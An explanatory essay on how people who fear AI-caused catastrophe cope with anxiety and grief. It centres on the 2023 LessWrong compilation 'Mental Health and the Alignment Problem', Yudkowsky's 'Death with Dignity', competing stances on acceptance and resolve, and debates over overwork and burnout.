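# Mental health and the alignment problem: how people who fear AI catastrophe cope, grieve and keep working

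## The 2023 compilation and the events behind it

Some people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and many more who only read about them, believe that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity within their lifetimes. For years they have written in public about what the belief does to them: anxiety, grief, despair, and a pressure to work without rest. Most of this writing sits on two websites. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The best-known collection of these writings is *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, which Scammell and DivineMango (2022) posted on LessWrong in April 2022 and expanded a year later. (DivineMango is a pseudonym.)

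The alignment problem is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site that Rob Miles started, defines the fear more narrowly, as one about future systems that can outsmart people and fail to do what their designers and users wanted. This excludes a system that obediently carries out a harmful order. The feared result is an existential catastrophe, or "doom" in community shorthand, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future.

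A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to an AI-caused catastrophe of that kind. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that the figure expresses a degree of belief, much like a bettor's. Someone who says 20% has no past catastrophes to count and usually no formal model, but would consider odds of four to one against fair. Two people who say 20% may mean different things, since some count only extinction, others include dystopias, and some count only what happens before 2040. The writer Michael Nielsen also complains that people in the AI industry treat the number as fixed regardless of what they do. This bears directly on mood, because someone who believes the number is fixed sees no way to change it.

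"Timelines" are a person's estimates of how soon advanced AI will arrive. According to AISafety.info's *Predictions about future AI*, forecasters base them on trends in hardware, software and investment, comparisons with biological brains, and the pooled guesses of experts. "Short" timelines are usually a few years. Timelines affect ordinary decisions about savings, careers and children.

### What the field's leaders expect

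In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invited meeting of leading figures in AI safety and neighbouring fields, surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with nine people at 70% or above. These figures are not quite p(doom), because the question covered all causes, not just AI. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, which some respondents preferred to keep separate. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

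The same people gave the year by which they saw an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2033, and 73% of respondents saw at least an even chance by 2035.

This group is self-selected, since few people build a career on a risk they think is small, and one reader of the results complained that the invitations favoured a single cluster of opinion. Researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave much later dates in a large 2023 survey, though it asked about a higher bar, the full automation of tasks or occupations. The middle half of their estimates ran from about 2045 to past 2120. Both surveys predate the advances of later 2026, and the same people might answer differently now. Still, a newcomer who comes away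 from these forums frightened has understood them correctly, because a typical leader of the field puts the chance of losing everything this century at one in four.

### "Death with Dignity"

The wave of writing on despair that led to the compilation began on April Fools' Day 2022, when Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He had co-founded MIRI, one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the post as three claims. The first is that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. The second is that the right thing to do is to maximise the log odds of survival, and the third is that the way to do this is to adopt the mindset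 of dying with dignity.

Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean progress in raising humanity's odds of survival, measured on a logarithmic scale. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and every doubling of them counts the same on that scale. Moving from a 1% chance to 2% therefore counts about as much as moving from 50% to 67%, so someone who thinks the chance is tiny can still make progress.

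*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short explainer, gives a psychological reason for making dignity the goal. People who care about survival but see no action with a decent chance of securing it often do nothing. They give up on research and lie in bed depressed, or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures. Yudkowsky advised, "Don't invest all your emotion in a reward you probably won't get." Dignity is a goal people can reach even if survival is unlikely.

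The date left readers unsure how much of this he meant. In a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, a colleague at MIRI explained that the pessimism was sincere but the title was a joke, as was the last answer, in which Yudkowsky half-pretended that the whole post was one. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to think in these terms. In a survey the year before, five of its researchers had given figures from 66% to 98%. Yudkowsky had already talked of "trying to die with more dignity" in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, but it drew much less notice.

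Some readers found the post steadying and others saw it as surrender, and people soon wrote more posts about the disagreement. One commenter said it had made them cry. When another reader asked how people could help besides doing alignment research, the same commenter suggested offering psychological guidance, since the idea that humanity is doomed is hard to live with.

Scammell and DivineMango published their first edition before the end of the month. They say they wrote it because many people had posted their emotional strategies after Yudkowsky's post, and they wanted something "more touchy-feely", about feelings more than dates and probabilities. The second edition came out in April 2023, after what they call large leaps in AI capabilities over the preceding year. One of these was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange and aggressive replies in February 2023 prompted an EA Forum post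 titled *Huh. Bing thing got me real anxious about AI*. Its writer had searched for resources and found none, although the compilation had been online for ten months.

### Inside the April 2023 edition

Scammell and DivineMango begin by warning that their document is not a replacement for professional medical or psychological care and that conversations of this kind can worsen existing conditions. They advise anyone who suspects a mental health crisis to contact a professional.

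They want to help readers "be okay", which at minimum means deciding to go on living while facing reality and the alignment problem directly, "with internal stability and rationality intact". Comfort that depends on avoiding the problem does not count. Their ideal is unconditional wellbeing, which does not depend on a person's p(doom) and would last even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero. They leave readers to choose whether they want to thrive, cope or only be less afraid.

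The compilers also assume that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another. Some readers may need to grieve, some to learn goodwill towards themselves, and some to turn terror into motivation. The collection therefore includes advice that directly conflicts, and the compilers rank almost none of it, so distressed readers have to work out for themselves which advice suits them.

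The part called "Alignment Positions" groups stances towards a probable catastrophe under two headings, wellbeing and determination. The compilers tell readers to start the wellbeing entries with a short post by Ruby, who asks only that a coping strategy keep a person in touch with reality. The next entries are Yudkowsky's post, Valentine's invitation to leave the conversation, a pair of posts by Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba on ways to be okay, and four others that defend play, a sustainable pace, ordinary life plans and hope. The determination entries are Ladish's reply and five others, including John Wentworth's, which treats the size of the problem as a reason for excitement. The sorting is loose, since Richard Ngo's attempt to reassure the part of himself that fears death is under determination, while "Death with Dignity", a scheme for getting people to keep working, is under wellbeing.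 The part ends with a passage by C. S. Lewis on living under the atomic bomb, which Clara Collier read aloud at a winter gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2022.

"General Positions and Advice" adds posts that mostly don't discuss AI. They cover guilt, sorrow, imposter syndrome (the persistent fear of being inadequate for one's role and being found out), the embarrassment of voicing an odd-sounding worry, and burnout. The section also includes a guide to the emotions and themes in each chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. Scammell and DivineMango suspect that the wish to avoid dying underlies most fear and sorrow about alignment, and they suggest treating a person's feelings about death separately from the alignment problem. If they are right, much of the relevant help existed long before AI. They give no evidence for this claim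 about death beyond their own judgement.

"Tools and Practices" rests on the view that most people who want better mental health have to do something different, not just think. It lists therapy first, for anyone with significant struggles, followed by meditation, self-love, deliberate grieving, attention to bodily sensations as a way of finding out what one feels, short sprints of productive work, and the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on thinking and motivation. It also includes "Dark Arts", the community's name for methods that involve believing untrue things or walling off parts of one's mind on purpose. The compilers do not recommend these for everyone, and the methods fit badly with an earlier definition of being okay, which requires facing reality directly.

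The last part, "People Resources", is a directory of eight therapists, twelve coaches and five other services. Scammell and DivineMango direct people with more serious problems to the therapists. They found nearly all the names in the EA Mental Health Navigator, an existing list of practitioners who have worked with effective altruists, and screened them for familiarity with alignment. Clients therefore don't have to explain the fear from scratch, but the screening doesn't show whether the treatment works.

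In a final note they concede that happy, stable people make more progress on alignment, but say they wrote the post to increase wellbeing rather than productivity, because "wellbeing is why we're trying to solve it". This challenges the many readers who decide how much to rest by how much work it will let them do.

### Reception and age

Readers thanked the compilers warmly, and one who had been living with a deep, low-level anxiety called the post a nice starting point. A commenter proposed a question-and-answer format, so that a person with a particular feeling could go straight to the two posts that address it, but the 2023 edition kept its arrangement by theme. Another asked for the view that "everything is going to be okay", or alignment by default, and the compilers added it alongside Zac Hatfield-Dodds's reasons for hope as a position a reader may hold. Readers disagreed most sharply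 about heroic responsibility, Yudkowsky's idea that a person should answer for whether an outcome happens, with no excuse that it was someone else's job. A reader also objected that the introduction's first line, which refers to "the reality of approaching superintelligent AI", treats a hotly debated conjecture as fact, which matters for people whose distress depends on how certain the danger looks.

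LessWrong lists pages linking to the collection from 2022 to August 2026, the latest being a post on mental health in the AI safety field. Some of the people it reaches are outside AI labs. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, a 2023 EA Forum post, the writer lists their qualifications as school-level maths and some basic HTML, and describes being "paralysed" by the thought that they can do nothing. A commenter pointed them to the compilation. The links are evidence that people find it worth passing on, but nobody appears to have measured whether it makes anyone feel better.

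The directory is the most outdated part of the compilation. In 2023, the therapists who gave prices charged between $100 and $150 a session, while coaches charged anywhere from nothing to $500. Even on the day of the update, one therapist was fully booked, one coach was on indefinite leave, and another's free sessions depended on funding that had not yet arrived. At least two other practitioners volunteered in the comments, and the compilers agreed to add them. In late 2026, the directory is best used as a list of names to check.

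### What AISafety.info offers a frightened newcomer

A worried visitor to AISafety.info who wants to act would probably begin with the page *How can I help?* It recommends finding other people interested in AI safety and reading about whatever parts of the problem appeal to the visitor. It also suggests checking, before any big step, whether one's finances, psychology and health are in good enough shape, and compares this to putting on one's own oxygen mask first on a plane.

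AISafety.info's *How can I update my emotional state regarding the urgency of AI safety?* recommends a "sweet spot" in which the danger is vivid enough to motivate a person but not so vivid that they panic and act rashly. It warns that somebody who feels nothing will pay lip service to the problem, and that some people have been frightened enough to propose dangerous measures that would make things worse. It advises readers to consider their productivity, mental health and wellbeing before deciding how emotionally involved to get, and says that talking it over with someone can help.

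The AISafety.info page overlaps considerably with Scammell and DivineMango's compilation. Both leave the right level of feeling to the individual, and they link to several of the same posts, including Nate Soares's series *Replacing Guilt* and Anna Salamon's essay on emergencies. But AISafety.info treats emotion mainly as a way to regulate action, and the one technique it describes in detail is meant to intensify emotion. It suggests that a reader for whom the risk seems unreal can picture their own family and friends dying. This might suit someone who agrees with the arguments and feels nothing, but it is very bad advice for someone already lying awake. The page links to a separate piece on looking after oneself, but it has no warning about mental health crises and no list of therapists. A frightened newcomer would do better to start with the compilation and read its opening warning first.

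## Competing views on how to feel about a probable catastrophe

Ruby's short post of April 2022, the first stance in the compilation, advised readers to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves, avoid rash or unilateral action, be patient about helping, and find what works for them. Three years later he still agreed with all of it, but didn't think it was a real answer for someone who expects to lose everyone within a decade or two. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), his second attempt, argues much more fully for letting oneself grieve.

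### Grief and acceptance

Ruby's closest comparison is loving someone with a terminal illness who has an uncertain but small number of years left. Doctors have no effective treatment, although an experimental one might turn up, or Ruby might even develop it himself. But AI threatens everyone, including Ruby, so he can't console himself that the people and things he cares about will carry on. Until recently he also believed that technology would let people live for thousands of years, and he grieves for that life as well as the ordinary one. He became a father in 2024 and doesn't know whether his daughter will reach adolescence.

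One reader thought the comparison odd, because a cancer prognosis rests on case histories and there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. Another asked whether the glorious future had ever been likely, since it depended on the same technological progress that now threatens extinction. If it wasn't, Ruby is grieving for something that was never a realistic prospect. Ruby answered that his hope had been justified, though not obviously, when there seemed to be much more time. Even if the reader was right, people do grieve for things they were never likely to have, and they need an outlet for that grief.

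Ruby thinks it is legitimate for a person to feel better by making their beliefs more accurate or by changing the situation, but not by drifting towards a false belief or by shifting their attention in a way that makes them worse at dealing with whatever caused the feeling. Keeping a gratitude journal is legitimate by this standard because it puts good things beside the bad ones, while drugs and addictive video games are not. Ruby thinks humanity is in danger because too many people believe what is convenient, and he doesn't want to be one of them.

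Ruby calls fighting an unpleasant emotion "Struggling" and making room for it "Acceptance", an approach he adapted from acceptance and commitment therapy and its relatives. Accepting an emotion doesn't require liking it, approving of its cause or giving up on changing the world. Ruby holds that people can tolerate almost any emotion and can have several at once, and that his own desperation to escape a feeling makes him less effective. When he stops fighting, the dread often recedes for a while and he can enjoy a meal or time with his child. He admits he is puzzled that accepting a feeling in order to be rid of it sometimes works, since that is technically still Struggling.

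Ruby's next step is to pursue whatever is still worth having. He asks whether someone who lost $999,000 of their million dollars in a fire would burn the last thousand. He calls enjoying good things now "harvesting" and preparing for later ones "sowing". Most of the possible value lies in the future, because there could be so much of it, but people need some enjoyment to function, and the future may not come. He also suspects that someone who never enjoys anything loses sight of what the work is for. A high chance of doom shifts the balance towards the present in theory, but he thinks that in practice the balance depends mostly on what a particular person needs to flourish.

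Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, recommends grieving on purpose. In *Deliberate Grieving*, he describes an "orientation" step, in which a person explores what is missing until they understand what the world is like without it, followed by "catharsis" when they fully grasp that it is gone. Orientation can take hours or months. Gretta Duleba, who helps people with relationship problems and has three children, also treats grief about the future as something to practise. She spends time in it, puts it aside, and returns to it later, because nobody can absorb so large a loss at once. She warns that people who numb themselves instead end up sleepwalking through their lives.

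Letting go doesn't work for everyone. One reader of Duleba's essay agreed that it was probably the best course but was still not okay. The reader was thinking of leaving LessWrong for good, and envied their wife, who had never heard of any of it.

### Conduct as the measure

Duncan Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay* (2023), written alongside Duleba's essay, advises people not to define victory in terms of something they can't control. Someone who can't feel okay until another person acknowledges a certain fact depends on that person, who may refuse out of spite or merely because they see things differently. For nearly everyone, humanity's survival is at least as hard to control. Sabien proposes defining victory as having done one's best throughout with what one had. Extinction would then still be a tragedy, but it would not destroy a person's sense of who they are.

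Yudkowsky's "dignity" is tied more closely to the outcome, because dignity points measure gains in humanity's odds of survival. Ruby recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel, at gut level, that it has at least a 70% chance of success. If that is true, many people who work for survival itself must be fooling themselves about their chances, whereas a plan to make a modest contribution might well clear 70%. Ruby had a similar motive when his wife had cancer, from which she recovered. He did many things so that he would never look back and think of something he had failed to try.

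An obvious objection is that changing a goal because one can't reach it is a kind of self-deception, and a commenter on Sabien's essay suspected this of one version of the idea. Nate Soares, in a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, insists that "we will be measured only by what actually happens". The two positions are compatible if a person still wants survival and changes only the standard by which they judge themselves. The risk is that they judge themselves so generously that they stop checking whether their work helps.

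Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* in December 2025, at Arnold's request, to explain how he stays sane, though he expected it to help almost nobody. He begins with his distaste for drama. He considers going mad as the world ends a cliché that he wouldn't write for an intelligent character, so he declines to behave that way. He also refuses to make the end of the world about him. He spent his teenage years trying to speed up self-improving AI, and he later reviewed his mistakes and changed his policies without making his remorse the centre of the story.

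His last method is to decide to stay sane. He avoids picturing himself falling apart because he thinks people can come to react the way they expect to. He makes an exception for illness, which medication may treat better. He writes that "doing crazy things because the world is ending is a skill issue," meaning that it may be solvable.

The commenter Kaj Sotala replied that someone whose sense of meaning came from leaving a mark on a lasting world may have no idea what a sane response would be, a problem that may have nothing to do with drama. The blunt answer in the thread was that staying still and dying quietly is already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. That sets a very low bar. Duleba and Sabien are more useful to a person in this position because they at least suggest what to do next. But Arnold had noticed himself sliding into melodrama,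 and hearing that he could just not do that helped him.

### Resolve

Jeffrey Ladish shares Yudkowsky's goal of raising the odds of survival but dislikes the mood of "dying with dignity." In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he calls the talk of dying demotivating and depressing. He prefers "playing to your outs," a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player's outs are the draws that could still win the game. Ladish pictures that player as careful and engaged, whereas "dying with dignity" makes him think of a patient who is peaceful but has stopped fighting.

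Ruby has mild doubts about playing to one's outs, which can mean staking the game on a complete route to victory with a 3% chance of working, such as a 10% event followed by an independent 30% chance. He thinks complete routes are too hard to find for AI, and that much useful work, such as talking to governments or learning more about the insides of AI models, isn't a whole plan. He also worries that people who need a winning plan will start to believe in bad ones. If the aim is instead to play the outs as well as possible, Ruby sees that as the same thing as dignity. Ladish himself says the two phrases differ in connotation, not strategy, so a reader can reasonably pick whichever keeps them working.

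The alignment researcher TurnTrout argues that bad odds don't oblige anyone to be sad. He grants for the sake of argument that the expected future is horrible, then asks which theorem about ideal agents implies that he "must be downtrodden and glum about it". He thinks people can look at the situation and do whatever makes them strongest and happiest, rather than act like characters in a tragedy. Ruby agrees with much of this but thinks it sounds like denial, and advises anyone with this attitude to take time to absorb their estimate before starting the fight.

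John Wentworth enjoys the difficulty of alignment. He sees a terrifying problem that nobody knows how to solve as a worthy one, and compares the feeling to looking down a rickety ladder into a dark tunnel and wanting to climb in. But he also says that most people freak out when they first think seriously about alignment, so he is describing a minority, and reading about his enthusiasm won't give it to an anxious reader. Soares treats despair as a reminder that there is something worth saving, because people only despair over things they value. Scammell and DivineMango caution that the related posts on heroic responsibility may turn helplessness into action for some readers, but that others who already feel overburdened may crumble.

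### Letting it change less

Everyone discussed so far assumes a large chance of doom. Justis, in a post that Scammell and DivineMango include as a counterweight, asks what a 2% chance would feel like. He compares it with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash (about 1%), from an opioid overdose in the United States (about 1.5%) and of cancer (about 14%). People have children despite these risks, and teach them to wear seatbelts. Justis adds that doom is probably overstated because it is a catchy idea, and that even the medium-term future is hard to predict.

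The comparison gets weaker as the probability rises. At 25%, the risk from AI would be larger than his three ordinary risks combined. It would also be worse, because cancer mostly kills older people and leaves their families alive, while a catastrophe would kill their children too. Scammell and DivineMango think the main argument holds only if near-term p(doom) is below roughly 0.4.

The case for saving into a pension weakens gradually as the risk of doom rises, with no sharp cutoff. If the savings become worthless only when doom arrives before retirement, a 2% risk cuts their expected value by 2% and a 40% risk cuts it by 40%. Ruby guesses there is a 3% or 5% chance that things go well, which would leave almost none of that value. But saving is also insurance against being wrong, since a person who survives without savings could be poor for decades. Even someone who puts the risk well above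 40% might sensibly keep saving some money.

Some people have stopped saving for retirement, judging by the title of Tobes's *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (2024). On the EA Forum, where the same writer posts as tobyj, a commenter regretted every pension contribution they had made, mainly because Google had released Gemini 1.5 that week. One model is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Another forum user, whose AI timelines had shortened by about twenty years in a few months, still saves for retirement but spends more freely and throws more parties. This approach leaves more room for error.

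Justis treats AI as one more way to die. Jurkovic, in *Mourning a life without AI* (2025), thinks AI will upset people's plans even if nobody dies. Jurkovic looked at a pair of winter boots and realised they would probably be the last pair, because Jurkovic thinks the world as we know it probably won't last more than a decade. Retirement plans, long degrees and house purchases all depend on the world changing slowly. Jurkovic had hoped to raise a family in a world like this one and now thinks that probably won't happen. Even someone with a low p(doom), who expects to survive, can have no idea what to train for.

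Ruby, who finds this outlook in C. S. Lewis's essay on the atomic bomb, objects to it for different reasons. Lewis writes as though ordinary people can do nothing about the bomb, whereas Ruby thinks they can at least lobby governments, companies and their neighbours about AI. He is also not persuaded by the argument that everyone was going to die anyway, because losing several decades of life is still a loss.

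Zac Hatfield-Dodds disputes the odds of catastrophe. He finds the situation very scary, but he argues that alignment may be less hopeless than it looks, that the field is growing, and that at least some of the remaining work will probably help. Ruby rejects any hope that rests only on "there's a chance", but his rules let people feel better by making their beliefs more accurate. By that standard, Hatfield-Dodds's hope is legitimate if his reasons are good. One test is whether they would convince someone who didn't need cheering up.

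### Whether feelings should follow the odds

Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, argues against feeling as much fear as possible, even if the world might end, because fear is an alarm for short bursts of drastic action and nobody can live productively in that state. Yudkowsky argued in an older essay that sorrow at terrible things is rational. Both can be right, since sorrow might fit the facts even when constant alarm is useless.

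In practice, feelings don't follow probabilities closely. In *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026), Michelle Hutchinson, who has a young son, describes how hard it hit her when a friend's spouse developed a condition with a 1% chance of being fatal. She is not confident that humanity has even a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI, and her feelings about that are mostly about her son, who might not reach adulthood. A friend pointed out that AI might lengthen his life in expectation, because the gain would be so large if things went well, and she found this surprisingly reassuring. Jurkovic still mourns after making the same calculation and getting an expected lifespan in the billions of years.

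Feelings can also shape forecasts. Ruby notes that depression makes every prediction bleaker. He adds that certainty can be easier to bear than doubt, so he feels tempted to raise his p(doom) just to settle the matter. The strength of a person's dread is therefore not reliable evidence about AI.

### Looking away and useful self-deception

Ruby calls himself a "Looker", someone who keeps the danger in view. He thinks people should spend some, but not all, of their time looking, and that most spend far too little. He would rather look too much than too little, even if it hurts him. One commenter thought this resembled an obsession, with mental rituals to keep the belief in doom high for as many hours as possible, and suggested privately imagining for a few minutes that p(doom) was close to zero.

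Hutchinson wants permission to look away. She still studies how the future might go, and the scenario *AI 2027* left her in tears, but she fears she will break if she dwells too long on her son's possible death. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments because looking at it directly would blind you. She sees her duty as improving the world and doesn't think that includes feeling its sadness. This seems right for anyone who finds that dwelling on the danger harms them and teaches them nothing new. Ruby's rule, read closely, forbids only inattention that makes a person worse at dealing with the danger.

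In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *AI Timelines and Human Psychology*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse talks about living in a "fast world", where AI is about to change everything, and a "slow world", where ordinary life goes on. Ruby discusses the same approach and isn't sure whether it counts as doublethink. He asks whether a person is setting the feeling aside for a while, which he thinks is good, or trying to avoid it all the time.

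The "Dark Arts" in the 2023 compilation go further and include believing false things. The short explainer *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* lists three ways to regain lost motivation: changing one's psychology, which would be ideal but has proved very hard; changing one's goals, as Yudkowsky proposes; or changing one's beliefs, which the explainer calls "hope". One of Hutchinson's friends, who has short timelines and thinks doom is likely, keeps calm by deliberately staying in the frame of "we will win".

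Yudkowsky rejects lying to oneself but accepts a technique that looks similar. To get out of bed, he sometimes pictures himself doing it and lets the picture turn into action. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and doesn't raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up. He concedes that people who believe their expectations shape reality may find that this works for them. The friend's "we will win" is harmless if it works like Yudkowsky's picture, but if it starts to affect which plans look promising, it has become the kind of false belief that Ruby fears.

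### Whether acceptance saps action

Parv Mahajan, in *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* (2025), describes grieving and working at the same time. Over one semester, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, went from being unable to do his homework to doing it easily. He stopped going to lectures and spent his days in the research building. For months he would look at a leaf or a light and cry because it might end. He wonders whether his youngest cousin will finish high school. He writes that his own effect on the risk "almost certainly will round down to zero", but he feels he must try now or lose the chance. He is lonely and loses days to what he calls "self-destructive rotting", though friends tell him he looks happier than he has in months.

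A 51-year-old professor told Mahajan that he would very probably live into his 30s and 40s, and perhaps even his 100s, and urged him to keep going to lectures. Someone in their mid-thirties said that some of this was just what being twenty had felt like. A 21-year-old who had been through something similar wrote that psychological pain isn't a necessary response, and that calm had made them more ambitious and improved their judgement. Mahajan agreed that the pain isn't necessary but thought it reasonable in moderation. He worried that feeling deeply okay could turn into an unfounded belief that everything will be okay. The 21-year-old conceded that feeling this way can lead people to do too little if they aren't careful.

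These individual reports can't show how acceptance affects most people, but they do show that it doesn't always lead to giving up. *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for the community's midwinter gathering, Secular Solstice, pairs "death with dignity" with the story of Hal Finney. Finney died of a terminal illness in 2014 and had arranged for his body to be frozen in the hope of revival. Prediction markets put his chance of revival at 6%. The speaker declines to take sides between emotional resilience and pursuing a small chance of survival.

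Ruby and Duleba disagree about what should come after acceptance. Ruby can't rule out a miracle, so he thinks a good person keeps trying to put humanity in a position to use one, rather than retiring to the countryside. Duleba tells people to keep striving at something, though it need not be AI. Her own work with couples does nothing to reduce the risk, but she hopes it makes the world a little more worth saving. Someone who follows her advice may well do less about AI, and she says that is okay.

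## Whether urgency justifies overwork

Duleba's permission to do less about AI is hard to accept for someone who thinks humanity has five years left and almost nobody is trying to save it. One 2025 estimate put the full-time staff of self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100. That is probably too low, but even several thousand would be very few when the field's leaders put the chance of losing everything this century at one in four. If each worker can shift the odds even slightly, an extra evening of work may do more good than any other use of their time.

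### The case for working to the limit

People who defend long hours usually attach conditions. A LessWrong commenter who works about 60 hours a week called 70 reasonable for someone who builds up to it. But they would bet that an organisation lowers its productivity by expecting more than 60 from everyone, unless it takes special care to hire people who can tolerate those hours. Another commenter has worked nearly as hard as possible since 2015, takes two to four weeks off a year, and would keep the same pace if AI were five years nearer or fifteen years further away. These two cases show that some people can work like this, but not how many, because those who tried it and collapsed are less likely to still be commenting.

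Heroic responsibility adds a moral argument. In chapter 75 of Yudkowsky's fan fiction, Harry Potter says that telling a teacher, following the rules and trying one's best are all excuses, and that "you've got to get the job done no matter what." A commenter on Scammell and DivineMango's compilation values this idea because it counters passivity. People who hear a distant scream assume that somebody nearer has called the police, and nobody may be responsible for a new danger such as misaligned AI. The commenter's rule is to check whether someone competent has actually taken over, and to keep pushing until they have. The commenter also complains about politicians who explain why they missed their climate targets, because explanations don't stop the sea from rising.

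This is a good argument for taking charge of a neglected problem, but it has little bearing on how many hours to work, since someone can take charge and still work normal hours.

An EA Forum commenter pointed out that stress and effort both come from the belief that the work matters enormously. That belief makes people change careers and work hard, and it also keeps them awake. Telling them to relax would probably reduce their effort too if it relieved the stress by making the work seem unimportant.

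Ruby's *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes a more selective idea from Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong. He imagines a trade between one person's selves in different possible worlds, in which the self whose work matters more works harder and the self whose work matters less gets more time for hobbies. Suppose an hour of work is worth three units of value in one world and one unit in another, and the two worlds are equally likely. Moving ten hours of overtime from the second world to the first gains thirty units and loses ten, without increasing the expected amount of overtime.

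Ruby would therefore work hardest when a specific plan is making progress, and would sacrifice less while nothing seems to help. This seems sensible, but a person in the first situation gets no rest from the hobbies they would have had in the second. People also have to judge which situation they are in, and a frightened person may always decide that every hour counts.

### Borrowing from the future

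Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, explains when extreme effort helps in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022). People can get more done now by skipping sleep, meals, exercise or leisure, or by running up debts. She calls this borrowing from the future. Missing a night's sleep may help with something due in five hours, but will probably hurt a year-long project.

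Whether overwork makes sense also depends on how well a person knows what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows why they are working overtime at a mind-numbing job. Salamon thinks nobody understands as clearly what to do about AI, so general resources, such as scientific knowledge, friendships and the energy to take an interest in something new, are more likely to help than whatever people give them up for. She wouldn't be surprised if the greatest danger came in two years or in more than thirty, but her advice rests mainly on this lack of understanding, so it still holds fairly well if the danger comes soon. It applies less to someone with a well-understood task and a fixed deadline, such as a safety test to finish before a company releases a model.

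Salamon finds the case for overwork more plausible for the few people with unusually good plans, though she has doubts even there. She sees others burn themselves out on machine learning internships taken because of AI risk, and thinks this makes no sense. She also objects to people setting aside their hopes of a partner or children, because she suspects it damages their ability to care about anything. She calls this the hardest of her opinions to justify.

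Tsvi, another LessWrong writer, worries about the loss of playful thinking. In a post that Scammell and DivineMango summarise, he says that people who give up what interests them to do more that seems relevant to alignment erase an important part of themselves. Ruby agrees that thinking out of curiosity can accomplish things that urgent, goal-directed thinking can't. A plausible reason is that people in a hurry look only where they already expect an answer, which would be a serious handicap in a field that doesn't know where the answers are. Salamon says many people have told her that they lost their serious hobbies or intellectual interests because of EA or AI safety.

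Elias Schmied argues instead, in *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026), that people trying to improve the long-term future can't be sure they aren't making it worse. A badly written regulation might backfire, and AI safety efforts contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People therefore need good judgement about their own work, but the harder they work towards a goal, the more they distort the evidence to justify it and the less time they have to reflect.

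One commenter answered that a group can reason well even when its members are biased, as a court does with a prosecution and a defence. Schmied replied that nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the far future, so nothing forces a mistaken group to stop. He admits he doesn't know how much weight to give his argument. He also offers little evidence that the damage comes from long hours rather than attachment to a goal. But the harm from bad judgement could easily exceed the gain from extra hours. One EA writer roughly estimates that someone who works 60% of the hours they could might keep 60% of their impact, while someone who misses a couple of large improvements in what they work on could keep less than 10%.

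### Guilt as fuel

In July 2026 Rodriguez discussed these pressures with Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Greenberg compares people who never stop to a runner who tries to win by running at full speed all the time. Even Olympic athletes who care only about winning rest and vary their training, because constant strain would injure them.

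Greenberg calls motivation that comes from beating oneself up "dirty fuel," a term he borrows from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. He concedes that it often works, which is why high achievers are afraid to give it up. But it does them a great deal of psychological harm and may eventually stop working. He recommends trying other motives, such as curiosity, other people's company or a reward, on small tasks where failure doesn't matter much. Guilt also has no natural stopping point when the need is unlimited. One respondent to his team's survey wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives."

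Rodriguez asked whether great fear was the correct response to a great danger. Greenberg offered her a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which a dial sets how much fear she feels. She said she would turn it much closer to zero, but not all the way. She also admitted that part of her wants to work hard so that people will admire her. Her answers suggest that stress and effort are less closely linked than the EA Forum commenter feared, since someone can want far less fear and still care about the work.

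Another survey respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout, the lasting exhaustion and loss of motivation that follow prolonged stress at work. Greenberg calls this cycle a bad strategy even for someone who cares only about results. Whether he is right depends on how much work people get done this way compared with a steadier pace, and on how much time is left. Unlike an athlete training for a race, people working on AI don't know the date they are preparing for.

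### An illustrative sprint

Suppose a person normally produces one unit of work a month. For six months they work at 1.3 times their normal output, then they burn out and drop to 0.5 times. These figures are invented for illustration. Someone could reach 1.3 by going from 40 hours a week to 60 if the extra hours were 60% as productive as the normal ones.

After six months the sprinter has produced 7.8 units against a steady worker's 6, a lead of 1.8. Burnout then reduces the sprinter's output to half a unit a month less than the steady worker's, so the lead is gone after another 3.6 months, or 9.6 months from the start.

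| Illustrative case | Sprinter | Steady worker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deadline at 6 months | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Deadline at 9.6 months | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Deadline at 12 months, no recovery | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Deadline at 12 months, normal output after 2 months of burnout | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Deadline at 12 months, first 3 months count triple | 18.6 | 18.0 |
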